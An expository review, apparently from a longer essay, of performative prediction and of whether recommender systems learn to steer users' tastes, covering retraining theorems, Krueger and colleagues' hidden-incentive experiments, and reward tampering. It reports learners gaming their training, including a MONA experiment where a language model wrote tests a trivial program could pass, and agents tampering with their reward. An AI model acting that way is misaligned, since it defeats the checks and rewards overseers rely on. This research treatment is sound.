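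The proof traces how a change in the model affects the next round of retraining. If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The slope of the loss then changes by at most εβ, which moves the best model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the one before. After k rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. In the click example, the ratio is 0.5 and the distance halves each round, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05.

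Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when the data respond only slightly to the model. In their example, the loss is βyθ, the model θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The only stable point is 0, but a model that starts slightly above 0 produces slightly positive outcomes, for which the best model is −1. That model produces negative outcomes, for which the best model is 1, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Without smoothness, a slight change in the data can abruptly change the loss's slope and move the best model far.

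Too strong a response also prevents retraining from settling. Suppose a user tires of a topic as the feed fills up with it, so that the click rate is 1.25 − 1.5θ, kept between 0 and 1. The stable prediction is 0.5. Retraining from 0.6 gives 0.35, then about 0.73, then 0.16, and the predictions soon alternate between 1 and 0. When the prediction is 1, the system floods the feed with the topic and the click rate falls to 0. The system then drops the topic, the click rate rises to 1, and the cycle repeats.

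Retraining may settle on a poor model. Suppose a user's click rate always equals the prediction, which puts ε exactly at the limit of 1. Every prediction is then stable and comes true, but the loss for a prediction θ is θ(1 − θ), so 0.5 is the worst possible prediction and 0 and 1 are perfect. Retraining that starts at 0.5 stays there. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration to the outcomes it causes and still have the highest performative risk of all the models compared.

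If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. In the click example, L is 1, so the limit is 0.5; the actual distance is 0.4. With a response a hundredth as strong, the limit would be 0.005. This supports Freitas-Groff's doubt about the size of the incentive, because if people barely respond to a change of model, a system that only learns is already close to the best it could do by steering. But we can't tell from this limit how strongly real users respond.

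### How a system could find the optimum

Engineers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data they already have. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, each on the data it would produce. Finding an optimum therefore usually requires exploring the whole distribution map or having a good model of it.

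An ordinary A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users, is a form of exploration. Suppose a company is predicting 0.4 in the click example and considers predicting 0.3. On past clicks, the new model has a loss of 0.25 and the old one 0.24, so the company would reject the new model in an offline comparison. In a live test that runs long enough for users to respond, the new model has the lower loss, at 0.23. Repeated tests could lead the company to lower its prediction to 0, even if nobody there had thought about changing users. Hardt and colleagues name randomized experiments, A/B tests, and explicit models of the response as the ways a firm can optimize for what happens after deployment.

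Small steps don't always lead to the best model, because the performative risk can have several local minima even when the loss has only one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe bandit methods that search more widely. After each deployment, the company sees the new data as well as the loss, so it can calculate how any other model would have done on those data. If it also knows an upper limit on how strongly people respond, it can rule out some bad models without deploying them.

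A company could instead learn the response from its records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as one of the causes of the outcome. Engineers add past predictions to the model's inputs and train it to forecast the outcome. With enough suitable data, they could recover the rule 0.2 + 0.5θ and work out that θ = 0 is optimal without ever deploying that value.

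The data have to be of the right kind, though. If a system always makes the same prediction for the same sort of person, its records may not show whether these people clicked because of who they are or because of the prediction. Randomizing some predictions solves this, and under certain conditions so does having only a few possible predictions. The experiments that ranking systems run to discover people's interests could therefore also supply evidence about how to change their behavior. (AI safety researchers use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs, and their experiments ask which training procedures exploit it.)

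### How far a platform can move people

Exploration is worth little to a company that cannot change what people do. Hardt and colleagues call that ability performative power and define it as the largest average change that any action open to the firm could cause:

P = max over actions f of the average, over users u, of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a user's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and E averages over chance. The researcher chooses what to measure, such as the time each viewer of a video site spends on radical content.

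A firm that trains on existing data provably has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where P is its performative power. A firm with no power therefore gains nothing from steering, but as power grows, the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. In the click example, a platform now predicting 0.4 could raise the click rate to 0.7, so P is at least 0.3 and the bound is at least 1.2. Squared error can never exceed 1, and the actual gain from steering is only 0.04. High performative power is therefore a sign that steering might reduce risk, but a poor estimate of the size of the reduction.

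Competition can also reduce a firm's power. In the simple market that Hardt and colleagues study, a monopoly that can personalize its decisions has the most power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce each other's power to zero. The researchers also consider a market divided evenly among firms with the same objective, where the outcome approaches a stable point of the whole market as the number of firms grows. A monopoly, or the same firms acting together, would choose the optimum instead. So by this theory, the large platforms that worry Russell most have more reason to steer than small ones do.

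Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power from outside the companies. Their browser extension randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared, delaying it by about 40 milliseconds. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers recruited in person or by email made 56,971 clicks during their usual searches, nearly all on Google.

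Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places took away more than half its clicks. On pages where Google normally showed a box of shopping results, ads, the box and a one-place demotion together took away 66% of the top result's clicks. These figures are relevant to the European Commission's case against Google, which had placed its own shopping service prominently and moved rivals down. The Commission fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

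In every order the researchers tried, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. A simple system that put the most-clicked result at the top would therefore have tended to keep whatever order it started with, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. Relevance still affected clicks, since the result Google ranked first drew more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

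The experiment shows that the order of results strongly affects behavior, but it wasn't designed to detect a change in tastes. The researchers assumed that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what a person does in the next, which would be false if a shift in preferences carried over between searches. They kept their changes small to make the assumption plausible. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had ended after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality.

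### Users with a history

The basic theory has no room for such carry-over either. Deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ is the distribution of data in round t, and the transition map Tr describes how people change. If ε now limits the response both to the model and to people's previous state, retraining is sure to converge when

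ε < 1 / (1 + β/γ)

With squared error, this means ε must be below 0.5, where the basic theory allowed anything below 1. An example from Brown and colleagues shows why the stricter condition is necessary. The next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the prediction. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so each prediction is 1 plus 2ε times the last. With ε at 0.6, a first prediction of 1 leads to 2.2, then 3.64, then about 5.37, and the predictions grow without limit.

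The same population would settle down if the company left any one model in place. But the model's effects would build up along the way, because people respond both to the model and to the state it has already put them in. Brown and colleagues show that the long-run response can be as large as ε/(1 − ε) times the change in the model, which is 1.5 times when ε is 0.6. Requiring this factor to be below γ/β gives exactly their condition. Because the effects build up, a short experiment could greatly underestimate the model's effect over months.

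A history also makes steering take time. Suppose that the user from the click example now changes gradually, with a click rate in each round of

0.1 + 0.5 × (last round's click rate) + 0.25θ

If θ never changes, the click rate still ends up at 0.2 + 0.5θ. But when a system switches from predicting 0.4 to predicting 0, the loss rises from 0.24 to 0.30 in the first round, then falls to 0.25, 0.225 and 0.2125 as the click rate drops. The total loss doesn't fall below what it would have been without the switch until the fifth round, so a company that judged the change after one or two rounds would reject it. With a discount factor above 0.75, predicting 0 forever gives a lower discounted loss than predicting 0.4 forever.

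Brown and colleagues define the optimum by this long-run loss, and they prove that stable and optimal models are close to each other if people's responses and the influence of their history are both weak. They concede that nobody has a clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists or to measure how sensitive it is. They suggest reading their guarantees as conditional, meaning that plain retraining is sensible if people's responses are weak enough.

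### Stability without assumptions about people

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, November 2026) removes that condition for a broader kind of stability. The result covers learning algorithms that update after each new piece of data. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of the models it used minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the data turn out to be. Standard forms of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in most machine learning, have this property when the loss is convex.

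Farina and Perdomo prove that if a no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, choosing at random among the T models it has used gives a mixture that is stable to within the algorithm's average regret. This holds however people respond, even when a small change in a prediction makes their behavior jump. Such jumps are common when institutions act on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. Feeds presumably produce similar jumps, since a post with a slightly lower score may not appear at all.

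In a simple case, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. No single prediction is stable, and a system that retrains on only the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. But if the system retrains on its entire history, its predictions approach one half, and the mixture of them becomes stable. Allowing mixtures also avoids the need to find a single stable model, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution when people respond strongly to predictions.

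Farina and Perdomo take this to explain why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. This is partly reassuring, because a system can learn from data it has influenced without endlessly reacting to its own effects. But regret compares models on the same data, so it ignores the different data that another model would have produced. In the click example, a no-regret algorithm would move toward 0.4, just as retraining does. A guarantee of low regret gives no reason to expect steering, but it also doesn't guarantee anything about the state users end up in.

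Another difficulty is that companies learn from samples of people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on some users will work for the whole population when both the sample and the population may react to it. In the worst case, people in the sample act as the model predicts, while the wider population acts against its predictions. For example, a navigation company could test a new model on drivers in San Francisco, retrain it on their reactions and then find that it fails across the Bay Area.

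Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error that loosen as the response gets stronger. They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, using a setting where a predicted risk of long-term unemployment gets people into job training. The more people enter training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee that the model will work for the whole population. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A platform that tried to steer its users would face the same trade-off, because the changes it caused would make its evidence less reliable. However, these limits describe the worst case, and retraining on people who have already reacted can sometimes tighten them.

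### What the theory leaves out

The distribution map represents changes in the data but not their causes. A better position on the screen, the discovery of a new channel or a change of opinion could each produce the rule 0.2 + 0.5θ, and any gain from them counts as steering in the theory. Evidence of performative power therefore doesn't answer Freitas-Groff unless it also isolates preference shifts. Simulations of preference dynamics fill this gap by assuming rules for how tastes change, and their results depend on those rules.

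Most of the theorems concern a model that tries to predict accurately. Ranking posts by the model's forecasts is a separate step, and it may change people even when the forecasting has settled at a stable point. The basic theory also attributes every change in the data to the model. On a real platform, elections, holidays and rival apps change the data at the same time, so the company has to separate their effects from the model's before it can act on the model's effect.

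Finally, performative risk measures how well the model performs, with no separate term for whether users are better or worse off. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes the field for treating performativity as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium, and argues that institutions should instead stay involved with the effects of their models. The mathematics supports part of this criticism. For the user whose click rate always equals the prediction, every possible habit is an equilibrium, and the theory ranks these habits only by how easy they are to predict.

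## Experiments on learners that shift their own data

Plain retraining does not reward a model for changing its users, but engineers often also train several models and keep the one with the best results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether adding this selection step can turn a short-sighted learner into one that changes its own data for later gain.

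The term "auto-induced distributional shift" covers only changes in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. If engineers train a crash predictor in summer, snowy roads will change its data, but this doesn't count because the predictor didn't cause the snow. For a ranking system, the shift can take two forms. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the system, as when inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away from a news site. Concept shift is a change in what given users click on, for example because a false story seems more credible to people who have seen it before. Concept shift is broader than preference shift, since someone who discovers a new channel will click differently even if their tastes stay the same. Neither form is bad in itself, since even a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

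Krueger and colleagues also distinguish three things that people tend to confuse when they say a system has an incentive. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's performance, and *absent* otherwise. A present incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way and *eschews* it otherwise. For instance, an incentive to memorize the answers to the final test is present because doing so would improve a model's score. Engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

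A learner may fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals because the learner is too small, has trained too little or is unlucky. So we can't conclude that a recommender's training hides the incentive to steer users just because the recommender doesn't steer them. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" (a programming term for small checks on individual parts of a program) that are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

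### A bad forecast that pays off later

In the supervised test, the learner gets no inputs and forecasts two random numbers with mean zero, y₁ and y₂, in every round. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while y₁ has variance σ² in one hidden state and is always zero in the other. Training penalizes squared error, so the best forecast for the current round is always zero for both numbers. However, if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be zero in the next round.

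An honest learner has an expected squared error of σ² + 1 per round. A learner that always forecasts just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but eliminates its error on the other, for a total of about 1.25. If σ² is 1, this cuts the total from 2 to about 1.25. The gain always comes one round after the forecast, and a learner that moves only part of the way, to a forecast of 0.3, increases its present error without reducing its later error.

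The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own action in the previous round, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting adds ½ to the current round's reward and lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0, so cooperation is worthwhile for any discount factor above one half. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which should make the learner defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it represents an influence on the future that the designers didn't ask for. In both tests, a learner fails by accepting a worse score now for a better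 one later. That same sacrifice can distinguish steering people's tastes from following them.

Ordinary learners passed both tests. Those in the first were trained by gradient descent on the current round's error. Those in the second were trained only on immediate reward, using REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it.

### What an outer loop adds

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Many learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop measures each one's performance. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned, and then randomly adjusts the settings. One advantage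 is that the outer loop can select for a different measure from the one the learners train on. Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, selected translation models directly by a standard score of translation quality.

The inner training in the unit tests still gave learners no credit for later effects. But each update pulls a forecast toward the latest random number, so a few learners stray above 0.5 by chance. These learners then do unusually well in the next round, and the outer loop may copy them before inner training pulls their forecasts back down. A larger population contains more of these learners, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy them. As Krueger and colleagues expected, large populations with short intervals often failed both tests. The prisoner's dilemma experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

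The outer loop judged learners only by their performance in the final round of each interval, yet they could fail even when an interval was a single round, which left the outer loop no longer span over which to add up rewards. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it instead picked up a correlation, since a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too and so has a better reward.

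They illustrate this with five learners that have all been cooperating until learner 1 switches to defecting. Learner 1 gets ½ while the others get 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others, say learner 2. In the next round, learner 2 gets ½ for defecting after a cooperative round, while learner 1 gets −½ because it defected in the previous round. That is the lowest reward in the group, so the outer loop copies learner 2 over learner 1, which only replaces one defector with another. A round later, both defectors get −½, less than the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators. Defecting raises the reward for only one round in each learner's environment, which isn't long enough for defection to take over.

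Krueger and colleagues tested whether a longer time horizon can also cause failure by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over the whole interval. Learners now cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round. An outer loop can therefore reveal an incentive that the inner training hides in at least two ways.

### A short-sighted learner that cooperates by itself

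The correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates how good each action is and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. With the discount factor at 0, the estimate is the average immediate reward that has followed the action. The learner in this experiment had no access to its previous action and chose at random 10% of the time.

If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, cooperating would average −½ and defecting 0, so the learner would defect. But when a learner usually cooperates, its cooperation mostly follows cooperation, so its average for cooperating stays near 0. Its occasional random defections earn ½ and gradually raise the average for defecting. Once that average is higher than the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defecting. It earns ½ once, then gets −½ every round until the average for defecting has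 fallen again and it returns to cooperating.

In 10 of 30 runs by Krueger and colleagues, the learner mostly cooperated. They show five of these 30 runs in detail, and in three of the five the learner went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The behavior persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. However, they had to give the learner an artificial memory of having done badly by defecting and make the first round follow a cooperative one. Without this help, it always learned to defect.

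That makes the result a weak guide to how often such failures happen, but it shows that a discount factor of 0, which all 30 learners had, does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each learner trains in its own copy of the environment, and after every step all the learners move to different copies. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner can return to a copy it has influenced until after the next selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reward for cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, which raises a rival's score and makes the cooperator less likely to be among the best.

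Swapping made learners in both unit tests behave almost like ordinary learners, though cooperation still reached up to 20% with ten learners and an interval of one round. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation, because a learner's current action was no longer closely related to what had happened in its new environment.

Hiding an incentive in this way doesn't prohibit the behavior, which may still occur by accident. It also doesn't give a system an incentive to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this approach because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

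### A simulated news site

The third experiment is closer to a real recommender. A simulated site has ten types of user and ten types of article. One user arrives at each step, and more loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network predicts which type of article the user will choose. The site picks the top article at random, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and the user then clicks according to their interests.

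Each recommendation has two effects on users of that type. Their loyalty rises or falls in proportion to their interest in the top article, which causes covariate shift. Their interest in the article's topic always rises at the expense of other topics, which causes concept shift. Krueger and colleagues based the second effect on psychological research showing that repetition makes false claims seem truer. They then assumed that finding a story more credible makes users want more stories like it.

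The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop. Each learner had its own copy of the site, and all copies started with the same users. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones, without changing the learners' settings. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. In most runs, a single type of user dominated the site within a few hundred steps.

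A more accurate recommender would change this site's users faster even without the outer loop, because showing them articles they like raises their loyalty. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared learners of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the outer loop was associated with more of both kinds of shift than ordinary training, but at low accuracy it was associated with less. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

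Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here, and it seemed to slow learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendation on one may be a poor choice on another.

The failure also raises a doubt about their explanation. With 20 copies of the site and a selection every ten steps, the outer loop evaluated each network before it could return to users it had changed. If the extra drift had come from rewarding networks for changing users they would later serve, swapping should have removed much of it. Copying may have contributed to the drift in another way. For example, a network that has become confident about one site's users will make equally confident recommendations when the outer loop copies it to another site, and these could pull the new users in the same direction.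 Copying networks at random, regardless of accuracy, would show whether the extra drift remains without selection. Krueger and colleagues don't report such a control, so their unit tests are better evidence for the mechanism than their news site is.

### How far the toy models reach

Krueger and colleagues stress that users change "by construction" in their simulated site. The experiment therefore tests premise 3, that training can find and reinforce such changes once they exist, but not premise 1, that ranking systems change real people. The result also depends on the rules chosen for the simulation. The pattern held as long as all types of user were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that if interests changed too fast, there would be less pressure on the outer loop to exploit the shift, because the networks would have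 to keep relearning their predictions.

The site also has no penalty for losing users. Exactly one person arrives at every step, however many types of user have been driven away, and the outer loop evaluates each network only on how accurately it predicts that person's choice. A company that counted its active users would notice the loss, so the finding about who uses the site is less relevant to real platforms than the finding about users' interests.

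The learners were tiny as well. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, and the news recommender had one hidden layer of 100 units. This mostly helps the unit tests, because it leaves little doubt about why a learner failed. But a real system has millions of users and many other influences on their clicks, which would make the benefit of steering harder to detect. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on a realistic recommender in 2025 or 2026.

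The outer loop may be the biggest difference between the experiment and real platforms. To use population-based training as Krueger and colleagues did, a platform would have to give each of many networks its own group of users and keep those users with it while the outer loop repeatedly copied the best networks. The automated searches that companies have described don't work this way.

### Staff as the outer loop

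A company can also select among ranking systems through ordinary A/B tests. If it picks winners partly by whether people come back, it could favor a change for its later effects on users. On this argument, the staff and their experiments are the outer loop, which could select for those effects even when the ranking model itself learns only from immediate clicks.

Facebook has automated part of this process. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes tuning the weights in the News Feed's scoring formula. The method tests a batch of settings on live users, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses that model to choose the next batch. One search varied nine parameters and used 64 live results. A simulator supplied extra data, but it tended to exaggerate the effects of changes, so live tests remained essential.

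This is a real outer loop, but it has less control than the one in the unit tests. Krueger and colleagues point out that Bayesian optimization, the general method Facebook used, acts only on settings, whereas population-based training also copies what successful learners have learned. An outer loop that adjusts weights could settle on a higher weight for comments because that brings people back, but it couldn't select and keep a network that had happened to learn an effective way to change a certain kind of user.

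According to *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), YouTube's engineers used Bayesian optimization to tune its earlier ranking formula, then replaced the formula with a small neural network aimed at long-term user satisfaction. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube later put AI agents in charge of much of the search for improvements. The agents rewrite parts of the ranking model's code, including the reward it trains on. One agent screens proposals on recorded data, and another uses the results of earlier tests to choose which proposals to try on live users. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run between one and ten. People provide the initial research idea and review the results at the end.

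YouTube's setup has the same two levels as the one Krueger and colleagues studied, but the inner level isn't strictly myopic because the ranking model uses reinforcement learning, with a reward based on what users do during a session. The outer level uses results that take days or weeks to appear. In one search that relied entirely on live tests, an agent adjusted four settings of the reward over two weeks and raised one of YouTube's main measures by 0.05%. Engineers had previously tried for months without finding settings that improved both of the measures they cared about. A gain like this could come from either learning or steering.

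Other companies are building similar loops. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes agents that schedule live tests of new settings, subject to human review, and store the results for the next round. In *AgentX* (2026), agents tested a ranking signal based on what people do after viewing an item, then used the result to design and test a more constrained version. Running more experiments doesn't necessarily make selection more effective. *AutoLR* (2026), which leaves live tests and launches to people, reports a failure called the KEEP ratchet, in which the search promotes a change that did well by luck and then compares later changes with this new baseline. The search can then accumulate apparent gains that nobody can reproduce. An outer loop that often mistakes noise for improvement will also have trouble finding small benefits from steering.

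### How long the tests last

An outer loop can reward only effects that appear before it makes its choice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users typically run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, which gives the outer loop many chances to select. But a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most run for two weeks or less.

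Changes in how often people return can take longer than that. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media may take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. Suppose a change immediately reduces a platform's activity by 0.2%, but gradually alters users in a way that eventually adds 0.5%. If the gain approaches its limit exponentially with a half-life of 30 days, it reaches about 0.14% after two weeks, leaving a net loss of 0.06%. After three months it reaches 0.44%, for a net gain of 0.24%. A team that based its decision on the latest figures would reject the change after two weeks but launch it after three months.

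Companies also usually reassign users for each new test. Users whom a variant changed in an earlier test are then spread between the new variant and its rivals, so none of them gets an advantage from the change. A series of short tests therefore works somewhat like context swapping. In the unit tests without swapping, by contrast, the learners stayed for many rounds of selection in the environments they had altered.

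Longer tests might not change many decisions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. The workshop participants generally agreed that effects rarely reverse direction over time. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic public evidence is scarce and that companies tend to reserve long experiments for their most important changes. An effect that takes a year to develop wouldn't show up in the Netflix comparison.

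### When companies do see the later effect

The known cases in which a change's short-term effect later reversed give some idea of what an outer loop would select if it measured results over a longer period. Facebook removed several quality checks, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. In both cases, selection over a short period would have favored the worse content. These results are about how much people used a service, so they don't show whether anyone's tastes had changed.

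Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured a change in users more directly. They tested whether the ads on Google's search pages affect people's general readiness to click on ads. They showed one group a new version of the ads for months. Each day, they also showed that version to a different random sample of people who normally saw the standard one. On any given day both groups saw the same kind of ads, so a difference in their clicking had to come from what the first group had seen before. The daily reshuffling works like context swapping, except that Google used it to measure the effect on users instead of removing the reward for changing them.

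People became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, and their willingness gradually approached a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this change to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google added the findings to the criteria it used to judge changes to its ads. Over two years, it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which benefited both users and the business.

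This is the clearest case of a company acting as the outer loop in the argument. Google measured how its own system had changed people and favored the versions that left them more willing to click. That is steering by the definition used here, though Google's staff did the planning, and the method they found was to show fewer and better ads. The system may also have changed only what people expected from an ad, not what they wanted.

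A company that wanted to rule out steering would have to restrict the outer loop as well as the ranking model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the closest recent extension of the idea. Its method trains an AI system to maximize only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful each action will be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a trivial program that always gave that answer would pass. The short-sighted method avoided this and produced better programs, even though its measured reward was lower.

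The overseer has to judge an action before seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depended on outcomes, the model could again learn to set up later rewards that its designers didn't want, even though the training was still short-sighted. For a feed, this rule would mean approving a new ranking model based on how reviewers expect it to affect users, without checking whether those users come back. It would also rule out the kind of measurement that led Google to halve its mobile ads.

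## Planning ahead and the manipulation of simulated users

Suppose a ranking system has one slot to fill and two items to choose from. Users click on item A with probability 0.5, however often they see it. Item B starts at 0.3, but each showing raises the probability of a click on the next one by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.8. A myopic system always shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3.

A long-horizon system compares total clicks. The first four showings of B get half a click less in total than four showings of A, the fifth does as well as A, and the next four make up the difference, so B breaks even at 9 showings. Over 30 showings, B gets 21.25 clicks and A gets 15. If the system discounts later clicks instead of stopping at 30, B is the better choice for any discount factor above about 0.82.

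A system given all these probabilities in advance would still choose B, so the gain comes entirely from steering the user rather than learning about them. A myopic system that experiments could also end up choosing B, because B has a 55% chance of a click after five trial showings, but it would only be responding to a change that had already happened.

### The path through the user's opinions

Researchers can look for such opportunities before training a system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are what it is trained to maximize, and circles are everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows a possible causal effect, and an arrow into a square shows what the system can observe before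 it decides.

In their diagram of a feed, an arrow runs from the posts to the user's clicks. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X, such as the user's opinions, if for every optimal policy there is a decision d for which

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the reward the policy earns, and X_d is the value X would have had if the system had made decision d. U(X_d) is the reward with X set to that value and nothing else changed. For example, suppose X is a user's opinions and d is the decision to show them political posts. U(X_d) is then the reward from showing them their usual posts if they held the opinions the political posts would have given them. If those opinions would make them click more or less often, the system's influence on opinions affects its reward.

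Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. A user's opinions after seeing the feed's posts meet this condition, but the opinions they had before using the feed don't, because the feed can't affect those.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. If there is no path, there is no incentive, but an arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another, and the real effect may be zero. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, which is what Russell and Freitas-Groff disagree about.

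Kasirzadeh and Evans extend the diagram to a system that makes a series of recommendations. They add a hidden variable for the user's opinions, because a record of clicks doesn't capture them. Two students may click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics next.

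In this diagram, one path runs from a recommendation to the user's response and then to the reward, which is what the designers want. Another takes longer:

recommendation → the user's later opinions → response to a later recommendation → later reward

Item B earns its extra clicks along this second path. Myopic training cuts the path at its last step, the later reward.

### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

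AI safety researchers had already studied a similar problem, reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. In the running example from Everitt and colleagues' paper, designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent walks past. An agent trained in the standard way gets the most reward by changing the settings itself so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward. The paper suggests that a feed that manipulates people's emotions to get more likes would be a present-day example.

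Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with that classification. A feed's reward function, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, stays the same however much the user changes. The user is part of the system's environment, so a system that changes the user changes how that environment responds.

The distinction matters because most of the proposed fixes depend on it. In one, the agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a harmless fixed policy, and then pursues that. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this fix and two others assume that the hidden thing the agent is meant to serve has no direct effect on what happens next. In a feed, this would mean that the user's opinions don't directly affect whether the user clicks. But if opinions had no effect on clicks, the system would have nothing to learn from. Everitt and colleagues had themselves warned that their assumptions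 may not fully hold in many settings.

A fourth fix is to have the agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. For a feed, this means rewarding predicted clicks, which *Agent Incentives* proposes and Kenton and colleagues also discuss. Engineers might keep the feed's influence out of the predictions by training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

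Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this promising but unfinished. Nobody knows how to build a sufficiently detailed model of a person's tastes, or how to update it for changes that the feed didn't cause. If someone became interested in politics on their own, a system that relied on an old model would keep showing them few political posts.

### A feed that polarizes its readers

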